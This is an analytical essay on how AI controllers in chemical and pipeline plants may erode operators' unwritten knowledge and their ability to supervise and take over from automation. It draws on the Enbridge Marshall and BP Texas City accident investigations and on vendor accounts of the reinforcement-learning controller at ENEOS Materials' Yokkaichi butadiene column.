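Operators know more than how their equipment is meant to work. ShadowBox Training's *Introducing the Mental Model Matrix* describes how researchers widened their definition of a mental model after a field study of eight petrochemical panel operators. The definition had covered a person's understanding of how a thing works, and the researchers added how it fails and the workarounds people use. An AI controller could keep newcomers from learning some of this, and how much depends on where people learn it. The field studies predate learned controllers, so what follows is inferred from them.

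People learn how equipment sounds and smells by standing near it. Kluge (2014), in *Controlling Complex Technical Systems*, writes that the first thing a visitor notices in a control room is the quiet, because the door shuts out the noise of production. Most control-room operators therefore lost this knowledge long before anyone installed an AI controller, though a steelworks control room may still have a view of the molten metal. Field operators, who work out in the plant, can still learn it. In nuclear plants, according to *Recommendations for Developing Nuclear Power Plant Field Operators' Visual Inspection Rounds* (2025), they make daily rounds to look for anything out of place. These rounds can continue under an AI controller, but an owner might cut them because the controller runs the plant so smoothly.

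People learn which instruments are unreliable when a reading disagrees with something else they know. An operator who opens a valve by hand and sees no change in the flow reading has a reason to doubt the flow meter. An AI controller removes many of these chances to learn, because it makes the adjustments itself and may compensate for a bad reading without alerting anyone. Field operators still have some. Kluge describes the field operator as a "human sensor" who checks that the instruments are correct, so the crew can keep learning if that person reports the results to the control room. Software that compares many sensors may also detect a slow drift sooner than a person would, but it would be less likely to detect that a gauge reads wrongly only after a certain contractor has cleaned it.

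Every plant also differs from its drawings. Fu and Gabriel (2026), in *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants*, say that no two plants have the same configuration, and found that labels on one controller's printed diagrams did not always match the names the controller used. Maintenance staff discover such differences when they trace a pipe or replace a valve, and will still do so under an AI controller. But a unit may behave differently from its design, for example by flooding at a feed rate that should be safe. Operators discover this by running the unit near its limits. If an AI controller runs the unit there instead, it may adapt to a limit without anyone learning that the limit exists.

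People learn whom to call by having to call others. Fu and Gabriel, who work for the equipment maker GE Vernova, spent part of their project trying to reconstruct a controller's wiring from 6,979 printed pages before they learned from controls engineers that the engineering software could export the same information directly. The project team had not known what to ask for, even though their own company made the software. Operators can still talk to engineers when an AI controller is running, but those who deal with fewer upsets have fewer reasons to call and find out who understands the equipment.

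Operators learn by controlling the process which instruments give misleading readings and what the unit's real limits are, so an AI controller threatens this knowledge most directly. Their other unwritten knowledge depends more on how many people the owner keeps in the plant and how often they talk to each other.

### How a plant forgets

Plants begin to lose unwritten knowledge when experienced operators retire. This does little harm as long as new operators face the same problems and learn the same lessons, but they may not when an AI controller runs the process.

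Suppose operators at a plant have to step in for 20 disturbances a year, spread evenly over five crews, and one of the 20 is of a rare type. Each crew then sees that type about once in five years. If an AI controller handles nine out of ten disturbances of every type, each crew will see the rare type about once in 50 years, which is longer than a career. In practice the controller may handle the common types and leave the rare ones to operators. Newcomers would then see the rare type as often as before, but with much less practice on the easier ones.

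Written procedures pass on only some of what experienced operators know. A veteran who reduces the feed when a level starts to wander may write down "reduce the feed", but not how this wandering differs from the usual noise. A newcomer then cannot reliably tell when to follow the instruction. The reasons for a rule can be lost just as easily. If nobody in the plant that Carvalho and colleagues observed had been able to find out why the instrument test required a cold reactor, the crew could only have waited six hours or guessed.

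Eventually nobody knows that the unwritten knowledge is missing. *Factors Influencing Attenuating Skill Decay in High-Risk Industries* describes a chemical plant in the path of Hurricane Harvey. The plant had flooded severely before, and its staff prepared for the storm. But none of the experienced operators could remember how bad the earlier flooding had been, and they did not recognise the danger. The plant lost cooling for a material that decomposes when warm, and the fire that followed put people within a mile and a half at risk.

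An ordinary competence test can't reveal this kind of gap, because the examiner writes the test from the same procedures that left out the cue. An outsider might find the gap by going through old incident records and asking the current crew how they would have recognised each event.

No study has followed one plant through all these steps. The field observers saw people using unwritten knowledge and Zuboff's workers described losing it, but we don't know from either how much worse a plant runs afterwards. Carvalho and colleagues chose a few incidents because they were informative, so those incidents are a poor basis for estimating how often unwritten knowledge helps or misleads. People may also behave differently when they carry a recorder. An observer can see someone use a cue but can't easily see a fault that another operator missed for lack of one.

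To measure the loss, researchers could build a cue that veterans use into a simulator, such as the way a level wanders before a tray floods. They would give veterans and newcomers the same fault, with the cue present in half the trials. If the veterans found the fault sooner only when the cue was present, the difference would show how much it helped them. Researchers could then teach the cue to some of the newcomers and test them again to see whether it can be conveyed in words.

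### Asking, showing and practising

Interviewers try to capture veterans' knowledge by asking structured questions or having them think aloud while they work. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, point out that these methods depend on people describing what they find hard to describe. The methods also take so much time that organisations can use them with only a few experts, and the results may be out of date before anyone reads them. The ShadowBox study suggests a partial remedy, asking operators how the plant fails and what they do about it as well as how it works.

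An apprentice can learn without written or spoken instructions by watching what an experienced operator looks at. The AECB, then Canada's nuclear regulator, commissioned an assessment of on-the-job training for field operators at the Pickering nuclear station. The assessors found that the owner's policies were generally consistent with industry guidelines, but that field operators' performance was not always consistent with the documentation, which an inspector could not have learned from the policies alone.

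To learn from a veteran, an apprentice also has to be there when something happens. At the plant that Carvalho and colleagues studied, some reactor operators were in their early twenties and had a year and a half of experience, while their supervisors and foremen had more than ten years. The veterans in such a crew can teach a good deal during a shutdown but have little to demonstrate on a quiet night under an AI controller. One process plant had automated only some of its reactors and moved its operators between automated and manual ones every three weeks. That rotation would have given newcomers regular practice, though the owner planned to automate the remaining reactors.

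In *Factors Influencing Attenuating Skill Decay in High-Risk Industries*, an operator at a chemical plant describes a similar policy of planning shifts so that everyone does everything regularly. The operator admits that people are still sometimes away for a long time, "and then knowledge is lost".

Simulators can supply the missing disturbances, and the experiments on refresher training suggest some benefit. Tacit knowledge is difficult to get into the simulator. A veteran could sit with the instructor and correct a simulated upset until it looked right, which may be easier than explaining it, but this can only be done while someone who saw the real event is still there.

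### AI assistants as a memory

A plant could also store knowledge in an AI assistant, and Fu and Gabriel have installed one at two gas power plants. When a plant trips, an engineer has to trace the signal back through the control logic to find what could have caused it, which can take hours and require a senior engineer's expertise. The assistant stores this logic as a network of signals and the blocks that process them. At one plant, the network has about 221,000 points and covers seven controllers. A large language model (LLM) interprets the question, ordinary software finds the relevant path through the network, and the LLM explains the result.

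The assistant preserves part of what a senior engineer does and is available at any hour, but it covers only what somebody programmed into the controllers. It can list the conditions that could have caused a trip, but finding the actual cause takes measurements from the event and engineering judgement. If someone asks about a block that exists in several places, the assistant asks which one they mean. On one controller, a single name appears in more than 150 places, so the person asking still has to know the plant.

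Fu and Gabriel tested the design on 40 questions. It used a twentieth of the text and about a third of the time that an earlier version needed, and it retrieved the same parts of the network in repeated runs. They did not measure whether engineers diagnosed trips more accurately with it.

Their abandoned attempt with the printed diagrams shows the risk of feeding old documents to an AI. The output for individual pages looked plausible, but across the whole document only about half of the connections the AI reported were correct. The team could tell because a better source existed. There may be no such source for what a veteran knows about a sticking valve, and once the veteran leaves, nobody can recognise a plausible mistake.

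An assistant needs this local knowledge to be useful. *Leveraging LLM Agents and Digital Twins for Fault Handling in Process Plants* (2025) points out that the same symptom can have several causes, each requiring a different response, and that LLMs often lack knowledge of the particular plant. *From Detection to Action* (2026) adds that recorded knowledge is scattered across many kinds of engineering documents. Collecting these records in one place would help even an owner who never bought an AI controller.

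Cho and colleagues make the best case that AI could preserve what experts can't say. They used 700 conversations in which a pupil had made a mistake in mathematics, each with a reply from a novice tutor and one from an expert. An LLM used examples of these replies to write out the steps that the experts seemed to follow. Earlier researchers had produced their own set of steps by interviewing expert tutors. Cho and colleagues then recruited people who had never tutored mathematics and divided them into groups of about 90. Each group received guidance from the AI, guidance from the interviews, or no guidance, and each person replied to five mistakes.

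Guidance the AI drew from the conversations narrowed the gap between novices and experts more than the experts' own account did. Cho and colleagues preregistered their plan, which makes it harder to pick out a flattering result afterwards. If the same held in a plant, an owner could give an LLM years of records of what each operator saw and did, and get back cues the operators had never managed to state.

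Control rooms differ from tutoring in ways that weaken this hope. The AI mainly learned how experts communicate their replies, but an operator has to choose the right valve, and good communication does not make up for choosing the wrong one. A written tutoring conversation also contains nearly all the information the tutor had, whereas a distributed control system (DCS) records readings and actions but not the smell that a field operator reported by telephone. The tutors supplied hundreds of examples of the same kind of problem, while a plant may have three records of a dangerous upset, including one that the operator handled badly.

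Once an AI controller runs the process, the records show mostly what the controller did, so an owner who wants to learn from the operators' behaviour has to record it while they still control the plant. The owner could also ask them to note, in a line, what made them act, which the DCS leaves out. Veteran operators could then check the AI's account of their work and strike out what is wrong.

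## Accident and outage investigations

Someone observing a control room can't easily see a fault that the crew misses. After an accident, investigators know what the fault was and can use alarm records, telephone recordings and interviews to find out who could have noticed it and why nobody did.

### Seventeen hours at Marshall

Enbridge, a Canadian pipeline company, ran its Line 6B from a control centre in Edmonton, Alberta. The line carried crude oil 293 miles from Griffith, Indiana, to Sarnia, Ontario. At 5:58 p.m. on 25 July 2010, it burst in a wetland at Marshall, Michigan. Ten days earlier, an Enbridge vice president had testified that the control centre's response time "can be almost instantaneous", according to The Tyee (2012).

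Enbridge staff in Edmonton took more than 17 hours to find out that one of the company's pipelines had ruptured. In that time they started the line twice, pumping in 81 per cent of the 843,444 gallons that escaped. Nobody died, but about 320 people reported symptoms, and the clean-up had cost more than $767 million by 2012. The NTSB's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012) is the official account of what each shift saw and did.

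The line burst in the last minute of a planned shutdown, when pressures were changing anyway. Three alarms appeared almost at once on the operator's screen. He had 29 years' experience but was requalifying, with a mentor, after six months of disability leave. Within five minutes, the leak-detection software, which compares meter readings with calculated flows and pressures, also raised an alarm for a severe leak.

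An analyst who interpreted these alarms told the operator that the cause was column separation, a bubble of vapour where oil doesn't fill the pipe. The alarm then cleared, as it always did once the oil stopped flowing, and the operator and his mentor stopped worrying about it. The pressure at Marshall stayed at zero for ten hours.

The night shift took over soon after 8 p.m. Enbridge did not require a written handover, and the new operator later said nobody had told him about the alarms. When he started the line at 4:04 a.m., the leak alarm came back within eight minutes. Another analyst, who had spent 20 years as an operator, also attributed it to column separation.

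A company rule required staff to shut down the pipeline if they could not correct a column separation within ten minutes. The shift lead used an unapproved draft procedure that allowed more time, and the operator kept pumping for almost an hour. The operator told a colleague at the Sarnia terminal that either the line had drained "or else I'm leaking". By five o'clock he was pumping in about 396,000 gallons an hour, but Sarnia had received only 71,062 gallons since pumping started.

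At 6:35 a.m. a shift lead, the analyst and an on-call supervisor discussed the problem by telephone. The analyst said the alarm was false, and the supervisor told them to try again. The second start lasted half an hour, and afterwards the operator told Sarnia that "something about this feels wrong."

On the next shift, an operator with six years' experience reviewed the records, saw how far the pressure had dropped on Sunday evening, and told a shift lead. Another shift lead then asked a regional manager whether to send someone to walk the line. The manager thought not, because nobody had phoned to report oil, and he was happy for the control centre to restart the line. Residents had been calling the local emergency number about the smell since 9:25 the previous evening, but firefighters had looked for a gas leak and found none. At 11:17 a.m. a gas company worker phoned the control centre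 in Edmonton to say that oil was getting into a creek. Staff closed the valves on both sides of the break within about a minute.

The operators evidently had the skill to stop a leak quickly once they believed in it. They also had plenty of time and the formal authority to stop the flow without fear of reprisal. They could see the zero pressure and the missing oil, but they lacked the understanding that meaningful oversight also requires.

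Column separation usually occurs where a pipeline changes elevation, and the land around Marshall is nearly flat. In the previous year, staff had attributed only three alarms on Line 6B to column separation, none of them near Marshall. According to the NTSB, the operators did not check the elevation or the alarm history before accepting the analysts' explanation. They all knew the software was unreliable during column separation, which gave them a reason to ignore its alarms. But a burst pipe that has lost a lot of oil also shows signs of column separation, so they were ignoring the alarms because of something a leak would cause.

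The software was right, but the staff rejected its warning and deferred to a colleague, so this was not automation bias. The NTSB found that the night analyst had become the team's leader without being appointed. Training the operators to be more sceptical of their software would not have prevented this, and could have made it worse.

Enbridge had adopted the ten-minute rule after a similar mistake. In 1991, staff at the same control centre mistook a burst pipeline in Minnesota for column separation and instrument error, and pumped oil into it for more than an hour. The rule was still in force 19 years later, but an operator told investigators that staff had become used to exceeding it.

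### Tested operators and untested advisers

The operator's lapsed qualification probably does not fully explain the first evening's mistake. His mentor, who had 30 years' experience but was busy with other work, was no more worried than he was. The operator on the next shift, for whom the NTSB recorded no similar lapse, started the burst line twice.

Enbridge required its operators to requalify every three years but did not require shift leads, analysts or supervisors to show that they were still competent. Operators and shift leads trained on simulated leaks every year, but the simulator did not reproduce the alarms from the leak-detection software, so they learned to recognise a leak only from changes in pressure. The analyst on duty when the line burst had been in the job for a year and a half and had never run a pipeline. The on-call supervisor had 20 years' experience of operations,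 but the NTSB concluded from the recorded conversation that the supervisor did not know enough to question the night analyst.

The NTSB compared this with a 1990 collision at Detroit's airport. An airline captain who had just requalified after a long absence relied on his first officer to navigate in poor visibility, and the first officer guided them onto a runway in use, where a departing aircraft hit them. Requalifying had not stopped the captain from leaving a critical judgement to someone who seemed surer. One collision doesn't show how common this is, but an owner bringing back a supervisor after a long break could test whether that person will challenge a confident colleague.

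The NTSB recommended that the pipeline regulator extend its qualification rules to everyone in a control centre who takes part in operating decisions. It also recommended that Enbridge train whole teams together twice a year, using the leak-detection software. By the same reasoning, a plant owner who employs a specialist to interpret an AI controller's alarms should test the specialist as well as the operator.

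### A tower that seemed to be draining

Enbridge's staff misinterpreted largely correct readings, whereas the operator at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, had to work with false ones. An explosion there on 23 March 2005 killed 15 people and injured 180. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) reconstructed the accident in its *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007). The explosion happened during the start-up of a 170-foot distillation tower, which separated a flammable liquid called raffinate into a light and a heavy product.

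The tower's level gauge measured only a five-foot span near the bottom. During the night, an operator in a small control room near the unit filled the tower until the gauge read 99 per cent. The liquid was 13 feet deep, above the gauge's range. One high-level alarm came on and stayed on. A separate backup alarm failed, and nobody noticed. The operator left about an hour before his shift ended, and the log contained only a vague line about bringing in some raffinate.

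The day operator worked in a central control room about 500 feet from the unit. After a hurried conversation by telephone and radio, he believed he must not send the heavy product to storage, so he kept the valve at the bottom of the tower closed. The colleague who gave the instruction thought he had been talking about the light product. At 9:51 a.m. the day operator began to feed the tower again, and liquid flowed in for the next three hours while little or none came out.

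The table compares the level on the operator's screen with the level that the CSB calculated afterwards.

| Time | Level on the screen | Actual level |
|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 8.65 feet | 67 feet |
| 11:50 a.m. | 8.4 feet | 98 feet |
| 12:42 p.m. | 8 feet | 140 feet |
| 1:04 p.m. | 7.9 feet | 158 feet |

Once liquid covered the gauge, the gauge's reading depended on the liquid's density, which fell as the furnace heated the tower. The operator saw the level falling slowly, as he expected during a start-up. The backup alarm did not sound, which seemed to confirm the reading. Colleagues outside could not check the level through the tower's sight glass because dirt had made it unreadable for years.

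When the pressure rose at 12:41, the crew thought the bottom of the tower was overheating. They opened a vent and turned down the furnace, and the operator started to open the bottom valve. Hot liquid began to flow out at 12:59. But the plant used that liquid to warm the incoming feed, so draining the tower also heated what was still inside. The contents expanded and spilled over the top at 1:14. Relief valves opened, and liquid shot out of a stack. The engine of a parked truck probably ignited the vapour. The operators had cut the fuel to the furnace by then, but nobody had stopped the feed.

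A supervisor with 20 years' experience of the unit left at 10:47 because of a family emergency and phoned shortly after one o'clock to ask about progress, but did not catch the mistake. Nobody had a true reading of the level, and the supervisor also concentrated on the pressure and suggested opening another valve to relieve it.

The operator could have found the error by subtracting the tower's outflow from its inflow. Soon after the restart, the control system showed 20,000 barrels a day going in and 4,100 coming out. The outflow reading was also false, but even on those figures the tower was gaining 15,900 barrels a day, or about 11 a minute. The two readings were on different screens, the start-up procedure did not include comparing them, and his training had not covered the calculation.

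The CSB criticised the display for showing flow in and flow out on separate screens, which an owner could fix cheaply. But Enbridge's staff compared the oil going in with the oil coming out and explained the difference away, so a better display would help only an operator who knows what the difference means.

### What the operator's certificate covered

The first problem at Texas City was poor information, but staffing and training made it harder for anyone to recover. The operator was running three units alone. BP had estimated that this would take 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift in steady operation, not counting any start-up. He had worked 29 twelve-hour days in a row and was sleeping five to six hours a night. The CSB judged that fatigue probably contributed, partly because the crew kept responding to the high pressure without asking what was causing it. Two technicians who knew the unit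 well were working on another one.

The operator's certification had not expired, but an inspector who checked only that would have missed the limits of his testing and the gaps in staff training. In April 2004 a technician had tested him verbally and certified that he knew how to start the unit. His last refresher on starting it had been a computer course in February 2000. None of the unit's certified control-room staff had completed more than 44 per cent of their training.

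BP's training department had been asking for simulators since 2000, and its head said cost was the main obstacle. Between 1998 and 2004, BP halved the department's budget from $2.8 million to $1.4 million and cut its staff from 28 to eight. Gan and Gan's model predicts that an organisation will cut back on skill when good automation makes the skill seem less valuable. BP cut its training even though the unit's instruments were unreliable, so good automation can't fully explain why owners let skills decline.

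The crew had also learned from practice to keep the liquid level high. In 15 of the unit's 19 start-ups since April 2000, including the last, operators filled the tower beyond the gauge's range because they knew that running out of liquid could damage the furnace. The CSB concluded that they understood the danger of a low level but not of a high one. Each safe start-up gave them more reason to think the method was sound.

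Managers could have corrected this, because the control system had stored the data from every start-up. In two start-ups since the beginning of 2003, the pressure had been high enough that the relief valves probably opened, and BP investigated neither start-up. Staff had also overfilled another tower on the same unit in 1994, releasing a cloud of vapour.

BP's own investigators put more weight on the actions of the people in the unit that same morning. They listed the start-up procedures and "application of knowledge and skills" among four critical factors, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *BP issues recommendations to prevent recurrence of fatal explosion* (2006). The company said it would discipline the employees directly responsible for the unit, and it dismissed several people at the refinery, according to EHS Today's *CSB on Refinery Blast*.

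The CSB agreed that the crew had made errors, but asked why such errors were likely. It quoted the safety expert Trevor Kletz, who compared blaming accidents on human failing to blaming falls on gravity. An investigator who stops at the operator's last action will find operator error in almost any control-room accident. Counts of accidents attributed to operator error are therefore poor evidence about whether people can supervise automation.

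### Past floods at Crosby

Past experience gave the crew at Texas City false confidence. *Factors Influencing Attenuating Skill Decay in High-Risk Industries* reports a different problem at Arkema's chemical plant in Crosby, Texas. As Hurricane Harvey approached in 2017, nobody there could remember how severe an earlier flood had been.

This was also a failure of understanding, but it concerned a hazard outside the process and happened before anyone had to take over from a controller. More practice at running the plant by hand would not have taught the staff how high the water might rise, but a record of how high it rose last time and which equipment it disabled might have. The case is only weak evidence that better memory would have saved the plant, though, because people who remembered the earlier flood perfectly could still have underestimated a worse one.

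The same review describes an accident during a rare maintenance job at a sulphuric acid alkylation plant, which makes a component of petrol. Workers had to isolate and empty two vessels but closed only one valve. The control system showed signs of a leak, but nobody recognised them, so, as at Marshall, nobody acted on the information. Flammable liquid collected and caught fire, and an operator suffered second-degree burns.

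### Recovering by hand

On 23 December 2015, attackers broke into the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies and cut power to about 225,000 customers. Staff restored it within hours by going to substations and closing the circuit breakers by hand. In March 2019, the Norwegian aluminium producer Norsk Hydro was hit by ransomware, which encrypts files so that attackers can demand payment. The company switched part of its production to manual operation while it rebuilt its computer systems.

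In both cases, people worked without the usual computers. To tell whether veterans or retired staff made this possible, we would need to know who did which jobs and whether less experienced colleagues could have done the same with written instructions. The equipment mattered too, because even a skilled worker can't close a breaker by hand if the owner has removed the means to do it.

The attacks also made it obvious that the computers had failed. The recoveries are therefore evidence that people can take over when automation is off, but not that they can detect errors in automation that is still running. Customers can also wait several hours for power to return, whereas some process faults give an operator only minutes to respond.

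The operator at Marshall who went back through the records provides better evidence about how people notice faults. With six years' experience, he questioned an explanation that people with 20 and 30 years had accepted. He had not been on shift when they settled on it, which may have mattered more than how long he had done the job. An owner could therefore ask someone from outside the shift to look at any alarm that remains unexplained. That person would also need the authority to stop the process, since at Marshall a manager far from the control room still approved another start.

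### Cues that look obvious afterwards

Leak alarms were routine for the staff involved in the Marshall rupture, though each one looks like proof to a reader who already knows that the pipe burst. In 2010, staff called an analyst about a leak alarm an average of 1.6 to 4.2 times per 12-hour shift, or roughly 1,200 to 3,100 times a year. Few of the operators and shift leads involved had ever experienced a rupture, and an analyst who always said that the pipe was intact would have been right almost every time.

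Some of the criticism still holds despite this objection. Such alarms were common across the control centre but rare on Line 6B, and few could have coincided with hours of zero pressure and hundreds of thousands of gallons of missing oil. The high-level alarm at Texas City is weaker evidence of a missed warning. Operators had exceeded its limit 65 times in 19 start-ups, so they could not have known from the alarm alone that this start-up would end differently.

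The evidence about what people believed also varies in strength. The Marshall operator's remark that he might have a leak comes from a conversation at the time. The Sarnia operator told investigators afterwards that he had warned the shift leads and the analyst about a leak, and that the analyst had dismissed his concerns. He may well be right, but by then he knew what had happened. At Texas City, BP threatened to discipline the crew within two months of the accident, which gave them a reason to be careful about what they said.

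Case selection is a bigger problem, because investigators seldom write long reports about incidents in which an operator doubted a gauge, checked it and shut the plant down. Their reports can show how oversight fails and which conditions were missing, but not how often it fails. To measure that, a plant's owner would need to record the faults that operators catch as well as those they miss.

All the control systems in these cases were conventional automation. A lack of published investigations that attribute an accident to an AI controller would be weak evidence that AI controllers are safe. The NTSB and the CSB each took about two years to finish their reports, so an accident in 2025 might not have a final report yet. If few plants use AI for closed-loop control, even a high accident rate would produce few accidents. An investigator might also record an AI controller's bad setpoint as an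 operator's failure to intervene.

Enbridge's leak-detection software compared a model of the pipeline with meter readings, and it was least reliable when the line was starting or stopping. An AI controller may be similarly unreliable in conditions its training did not cover, and the people watching it may get used to explaining away its odd behaviour. Investigators could work out what happened at Marshall and Texas City because the control systems had stored the readings and alarms. After an accident involving an AI controller, they would also need to know which version was running, what data it had received and what it had tried to do. If the owner does not keep those records, investigators could be unable to tell whether the controller or the operator was at fault.

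## Records from plants run by AI controllers

Unlike information about the accidents at Marshall and Texas City, most information about AI controllers in daily use comes from the companies that run or sell them. The fullest account describes a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, where ENEOS Materials makes butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. An AI controller began setting two of the column's valves in January 2022.

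### Two valves at Yokkaichi

The column separates butadiene from substances that boil at nearly the same temperature. Steam and waste heat from other processes heat it, but the supply of waste heat varies. Operators had to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible, and rain or a sudden change in air temperature could upset the balance. In *"A world's first" is now routine*, published by Yokogawa, which supplied the AI, plant staff say they had tried and failed to automate the two valves with conventional control. So operators adjusted them by hand about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a report on a talk by ENEOS Materials manager Yoshiro Sakura at Yokogawa's 2026 user conference.

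Yokogawa proposed the project in 2020, when JSR still owned the plant. The AI uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and receives a score for the results. Trial and error on a live column would be dangerous, so Yokogawa ran the trials on a simulator. About 30 trials are usually enough, according to a Yokogawa vice president in Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*.

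The companies then compared the AI's choices with past operating data, including data from times when problems occurred. Yokogawa (2022) reported that they also checked whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. For six months the AI ran in advisory mode, in which operators reviewed its recommendations and typed the settings they accepted into the distributed control system (DCS).

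On 17 January 2022, the AI began setting the valves directly. It ran for 35 days, five more than the target, and stopped because the unit was due for annual maintenance. During the run, no one took manual control and no product failed its specification. The AI started again in April, and ENEOS Materials agreed to adopt it formally in March 2023. Sakura said in 2026 that the AI had worked for more than four years without any problem related to the model.

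Sakura said "the AI model was never the only safety barrier." Fixed rules limit what the AI can do, the plant's existing alarms and interlocks still work, and operators can switch the AI off.

### How far to trust the companies' figures

Yokogawa (2023) reports that the AI used 40 per cent less steam than manual control over almost a year, while the outdoor temperature varied by about 40 °C. A footnote limits the comparison to the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, so the saving for the whole plant was presumably a smaller percentage. Yokogawa doesn't explain how it allowed for differences in weather or production between the periods it compared.

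Yokogawa sells the AI and sponsored Control Global's coverage of the conference. Still, ENEOS Materials is unlikely to have left the AI in charge for four years if the butadiene kept failing its specification. The company also said in *スマート保安官民協議会 高圧ガス保安部会 進捗報告* (2024), a progress report to a Japanese government council, that it had started a second AI control project. This is decent evidence that the AI controls the column well. We can infer much less about the operators, because neither company reports a test of how well operators detect faults or run the column without the AI.

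The accounts also disagree about whether the AI changed after the 2022 maintenance shutdown. In its 2023 announcement, Yokogawa said the same model could stay in use afterwards. *Smart control, real impact* (Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues, 2025), written by employees of Yokogawa and its subsidiary KBC, says the model resumed without retraining. But in its interview with the plant staff, Yokogawa says a new, more stable version took over in April 2022. If so, the operators had spent six months getting to know one version in advisory mode and then had to supervise another. Yokogawa doesn't mention a second advisory period.

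### Operators who asked to stop the AI

During the 35-day run, operators called a member of the production team several times to ask whether they could stop the AI. The team member later said the operators were nervous because the AI did things with the valves that they had not thought of.

The calls show that operators were watching, that some doubted what they saw, and that at least some did not feel free to act on their doubts without asking. Nobody took over during the run, so the AI must have stayed in control after every call. It seems to have been right each time, but if it had been wrong, the call would have used up time the operator needed. A simple rule would let an operator stop the AI first and phone afterwards.

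A demonstration with a 30-day target is poor evidence of how freely operators use a stop button, because an operator who pressed it on day 29 would have ended an attempt at a world first. Shift records from after the demonstration would be better evidence of the operators' authority.

If the AI opens both valves in a way no operator would, the person watching can't easily tell whether the move is clever or a mistake. The plant staff say people can also gain new know-how by watching these unfamiliar movements. They may be right, and the owner could check by asking operators to predict the AI's next setting before they see it. If operators are learning from the AI, their predictions should improve over time.

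The staff told Yokogawa that operators now feel comfortable leaving the valves to the AI, and one said the current model was 100 per cent reliable. In the life-support experiments, people who had seen an aid fail were less inclined to trust it without checking. The operators at Yokkaichi, by contrast, had doubted the AI and it turned out to be right.

### About 140,000 rounds

One adjustment every 15 minutes makes four an hour, or 96 a day. Over four years, that comes to

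*96 × 365 × 4 = 140,160*

rounds that operators no longer do. If maintenance stopped the column for one month a year, the total would be about 128,000. The companies don't say how many crews share the work. With five crews, each would have missed about 28,000 rounds in four years, or 7,000 a year. With four, each would have missed about 35,000.

These numbers overstate the loss of skill, because an operator learns far less from the ten-thousandth adjustment than from the tenth. The rounds were also short. METI's *スマート保安事例集*, a casebook of industrial safety projects from Japan's industry ministry, gives the expected saving as about 70 person-days a year. At eight hours per person-day, that is 33,600 minutes over 35,040 rounds, or just under a minute each.

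The AI saves roughly a third of one employee's working year, but operators no longer have to look at the column and make a decision about it 96 times a day. Operators who set the valves by hand also find out 15 minutes later whether the column responded as expected. Operators watching the AI can still check the level that often, but the job doesn't require it. Donepudi and colleagues write that the AI lets control-room staff move to "higher-level supervisory tasks". If those tasks include judging whether the AI is running the column properly, operators need the same knowledge they used to get from the rounds.

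Operators who learned the job before 2022 may have kept much of their skill, since the task is continuous, although the experiments on skill decay covered shorter breaks. Operators hired since then are a bigger worry, because they could have four years' experience in the control room without ever having chosen a setting for these valves. Some skill would have been lost anyway as experienced staff retired, which ENEOS Materials gives as one reason for welcoming the AI. But without the AI, their replacements would have learned by setting the valves themselves.

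Keeping some of the practice would take little time and lose little of the steam saving. If operators did 1 per cent of the rounds by hand, that would be about 350 rounds a year, taking 88 hours. Each of the five crews would do 17.5 hours, or about one and a half 12-hour shifts. Even if the whole steam saving disappeared during those hours, the annual saving would fall only from 40 per cent to 39.6. Nobody knows whether 17.5 hours a year is enough practice, particularly if several people in a crew share them.

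### Going back to normal DCS operation

When Yokogawa asked the plant staff whether they had worried about letting AI control a real plant, one replied that "we can simply stop the AI and go back to normal DCS operation". Most of the plant is automatically controlled in normal operation, but conventional control had not been able to manage these two valves. Going back would therefore rely on operators to work out the valve settings and type them in, a skill they no longer practise.

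The published history doesn't include a test of the fallback. In the advisory phase, operators typed in settings the AI had chosen, so they practised judging recommendations more than running the column. Nobody took over during the 35-day run. Sakura's four years without a model-related problem are good for production, but they also mean that no model failure has forced anyone to use the fallback. Operators may set the valves by hand when they restart the column after a shutdown, which would be useful practice, but the companies don't say whether they do.

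The job may also have become harder than it was in 2021. The AI holds the level with much less steam, so the column presumably depends more on waste heat, whose supply varies. An operator who takes over would start from valve positions that the crew might not have chosen. If the waste heat then dropped, the operator would have to work out how much steam to add and how quickly, without recent experience of how the column responds.

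A realistic test would be to switch the AI off for a few hours, with little warning, and have whoever is on shift control the valves. The owner could compare the operators' results with the AI's, which keeps the level within 5 per cent of its target. It would make sense to repeat the test in winter and when the feed changes, and to include the newest operators. If the owner considered the test too risky on the real column, that would be a reason to doubt manual control as a fallback, and the crews could start on the simulator that Yokogawa built to train the AI. The simulator could also reproduce a fault that the owner should never create on purpose in the plant, such as a level sensor that gives wrong readings while the AI keeps running.

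The staff say they can also fall back on the current model if the new one they are building doesn't work. This would protect the plant from a bad update, but not from a broken sensor that both models rely on.

### Fadhili and Kawasaki

Yokogawa (2025) announced in October that several AI agents control the removal of acid gases at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The process washes natural gas with amines, chemicals that absorb carbon dioxide and poisonous hydrogen sulphide. Yokogawa trained the agents on a simulator, introduced them in three phases, and connected them to its control system so that the plant's existing safety functions still applied. In early results, the plant used 10 to 15 per cent less amine and steam and about 5 per cent less power. A detailed evaluation was still under way.

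Yokogawa also lists a "significant decrease in operator manual intervention" among the results. Operators may be stepping in less because fewer things go wrong, or because they no longer notice when something does. Suppose they used to act on 90 of the 100 upsets that needed action each month, and with the AI they act on nine, a fall of 90 per cent. If the AI leaves ten upsets that need action, operators are responding as reliably as before, but if it leaves 30, they are missing 21. Aramco could find out which explanation is right by searching the control system's records for times when a reading left its normal range and checking whether anyone responded.

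When several agents run a plant, an operator may also want to switch off one and leave the others running. The remaining agents would then have to react to a person's decisions, which they may never have done in training. An exercise that only involves switching off all the agents at once would not prepare operators for this.

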